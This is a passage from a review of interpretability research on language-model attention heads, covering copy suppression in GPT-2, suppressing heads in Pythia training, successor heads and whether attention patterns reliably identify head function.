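McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to calculate how full attention to each token in the vocabulary would change every logit. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The pattern largely held on real text, where a token that received at least 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

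One test of where the head attends used each token's unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token, as the input to the query. For 95.7% of tokens, the key that matched best came from the same token. The match was much weaker when both the query and the key came from the tokens' input representations. This is evidence against the possibility that the head was simply matching similar vectors, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding.

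### How much of head 10.7 copy suppression explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and used average outputs for the rest. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. They measured how far this shifted the model's predicted probabilities, using a standard measure called KL divergence:

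effect explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept) / (shift with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. If removing the head's direct effect shifted the probabilities by 0.100, keeping only copy suppression would shift them by about 0.023. Most of the head's effect on the loss is direct, so measuring the direct effect covers most of what the head does.

Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%. Part of the loss is probably because the output restriction discards the head's effect on related words. For example, when the head attended to "prisons", it suppressed "prison" most.

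The 76.9% figure depends on the metric. The share explained was 82% when McDougall and colleagues used the average loss, but only 45% when they used the size of the change on each token. Causal scrubbing and path patching differ in the same way. The same restrictions also recovered more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, but less than they recovered for head 10.7.

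The test also filtered the head's real attention weights instead of predicting them. When McDougall and colleagues calculated the attention pattern from the model's current predictions alone, they recovered only 25% of the effect. This rose to 61% when they included related words and fitted an adjustment for each token. They have therefore explained what the head writes more fully than why it attends to particular tokens.

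Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair that occurs when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this self-repair to head 10.7 and the other negative name mover, which then have less to suppress.

### Suppression during training

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found suppressing heads in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They replaced each head's output with an average and chose the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. In the smallest model, this head puts 0.93 of its attention on the second "John" and directly lowers that name's logit. GPT-2's subject-inhibition heads attend to the same position but work mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention.

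Early in training, this model usually chose the repeated name and was correct only 32% of the time. Some heads were already copying that name, but the head that would later suppress it gave the second "John" less than 0.01 of its attention and barely affected the name's logit. A thousand steps later, that attention had risen to 0.85 and the model's accuracy had begun to recover.

When Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model, accuracy rose to 69%. This is good evidence that the head's development helped correct the mistake, but it was not the only cause, because the finished model still chose correctly 78% of the time when they replaced the head's output.

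### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified successor heads from their OV circuits, without using attention patterns. They collected tokens from eight kinds of ordered sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. They passed each token's vector through the first MLP layer, a head's OV circuit and the unembedding, then checked whether the next item received a higher logit than any other item in the same sequence. A head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it did, and a successor head must score above one half.

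This test requires "Tuesday" to score higher than the other days, but not higher than unrelated words such as "morning". It still separates heads clearly. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next head. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2.

They also found evidence of how the head produces the next item. Its input contains features for the last digit of an item's place in a sequence, so "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. When they replaced the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the feature for 7, the head promoted "eighth" over the other ordinals. Similar changes worked for many numbers and some months, but not for days or letters. The attention pattern shows only that the head attended to "fifth", so it could not have revealed this mechanism.

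On ordinary text, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B does more than find the next item in a sequence. Gould and colleagues removed the head's direct effect in 128 passages and looked at where the loss rose. Finding the next item accounted for 38% of the head's benefit. The head also completed acronyms, for example by attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD", and sometimes promoted an item later than the next one. An OV circuit can therefore show that a head performs a function without showing that it is the head's only one.

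Gould and colleagues also collected 64 prompts that required the next number or letter in a list. In all 64, head 12.0 contributed more to the logit of the right answer than any other head. They present this as evidence that the head is necessary for numbered lists, but a comparison of direct effects does not show whether the model could continue a list without it.

### Searching by attention alone

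Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for successor heads by their attention patterns instead. In each of three models, Xu chose the five heads that attended most strongly from the last item of a sequence to itself, relative to other positions. The table shows how accuracy changed when Xu replaced these heads' outputs with averages.

| Model | Accuracy before | Change, chosen heads | Average change, random heads in the same layers |
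|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38 points | −21 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −81 points | −58 points |
| OLMoE | 76.3% | −2 points | −21 points |

In OLMo, all five candidate heads were in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads does serious damage. In Pythia, the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 58 points, far more than removing the supposed successor heads did. The experiment shows that attention to the current item is a poor criterion for identifying successor heads, but it does not test the heads that Gould and colleagues' method would find.

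The same approach gave very different results on other tasks. For a task that required comparing two years, Xu chose heads that attended to the first year. Removing five of them from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads had no effect. But on a task that required recalling which city a person lived in, removing the five heads that attended most to the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. These heads attended to the wrong city almost as much, and four of them attended mainly to the first token of the text.

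### Comparing the head types

The table shows which of the six conditions for trusting an attention pattern hold for each main head type. The conditions are (1) an exact target that no other known rule predicts, (2) an output that promotes or suppresses the attended token, (3) a mostly direct effect, (4) attention that is either concentrated on the target or nearly inactive, (5) an ablation that measures the same behaviour as the score, and (6) few other heads that can take over. Brackets mark conditions that hold only partly or only in some cases.

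| Head type | What attention shows | What the OV circuit adds | What causal tests found | Conditions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | The token after an earlier match | Usually copies that token, but some heads suppress it | Removing five heads destroyed 61% of the gain from repetition in GPT-2 small, but 5% in GPT-2 medium | 1, 2, 4 (3, 5, 6) |
| Previous-token | The token just before | Passes on the token's identity for later heads to match | Removal hurt a small model only when later attention patterns could change | 1, 4 (2) |
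| Concept induction | The last token of an earlier word | Writes the word's meaning | Patching carried the meaning into a different translation | (1) |
| Retrieval | The needle token that the model is generating | Shows which answer the head promotes, especially if the answer is not in the text | Masking 50 heads caused most needle tests to fail | 5 (1, 2, 4) |
| Duplicate-token | An earlier copy of the current token | Probably writes a position, though the weights have not confirmed this | Removal greatly weakened the preference for the right name | 1 |
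| Name mover | The right name | Copies the name | Removing all three cost only 5% of the logit difference | 2, 3, 5 (1, 4) |
| Backup name mover | Varies, but about half resemble name movers | Most copy names | Direct effects grew after the name movers were removed | (2, 3) |
| Copy suppression, including negative name movers | An earlier copy of a token the model is about to predict | Lowers that token's logit | Keeping only this function preserved 77% of head 10.7's effect | 2, 3 |
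| Subject-inhibition | The repeated name | Rules out copying | Reversing the position signal made the model prefer the wrong name | (1) |
| Successor | An item in an ordered sequence | Promotes the next item | One head had the largest direct effect in all 64 list prompts | 3 |
| Function vector | No characteristic pattern, so researchers find these heads by patching | The output represents a task, not the attended token | In larger models, removal hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did | None |
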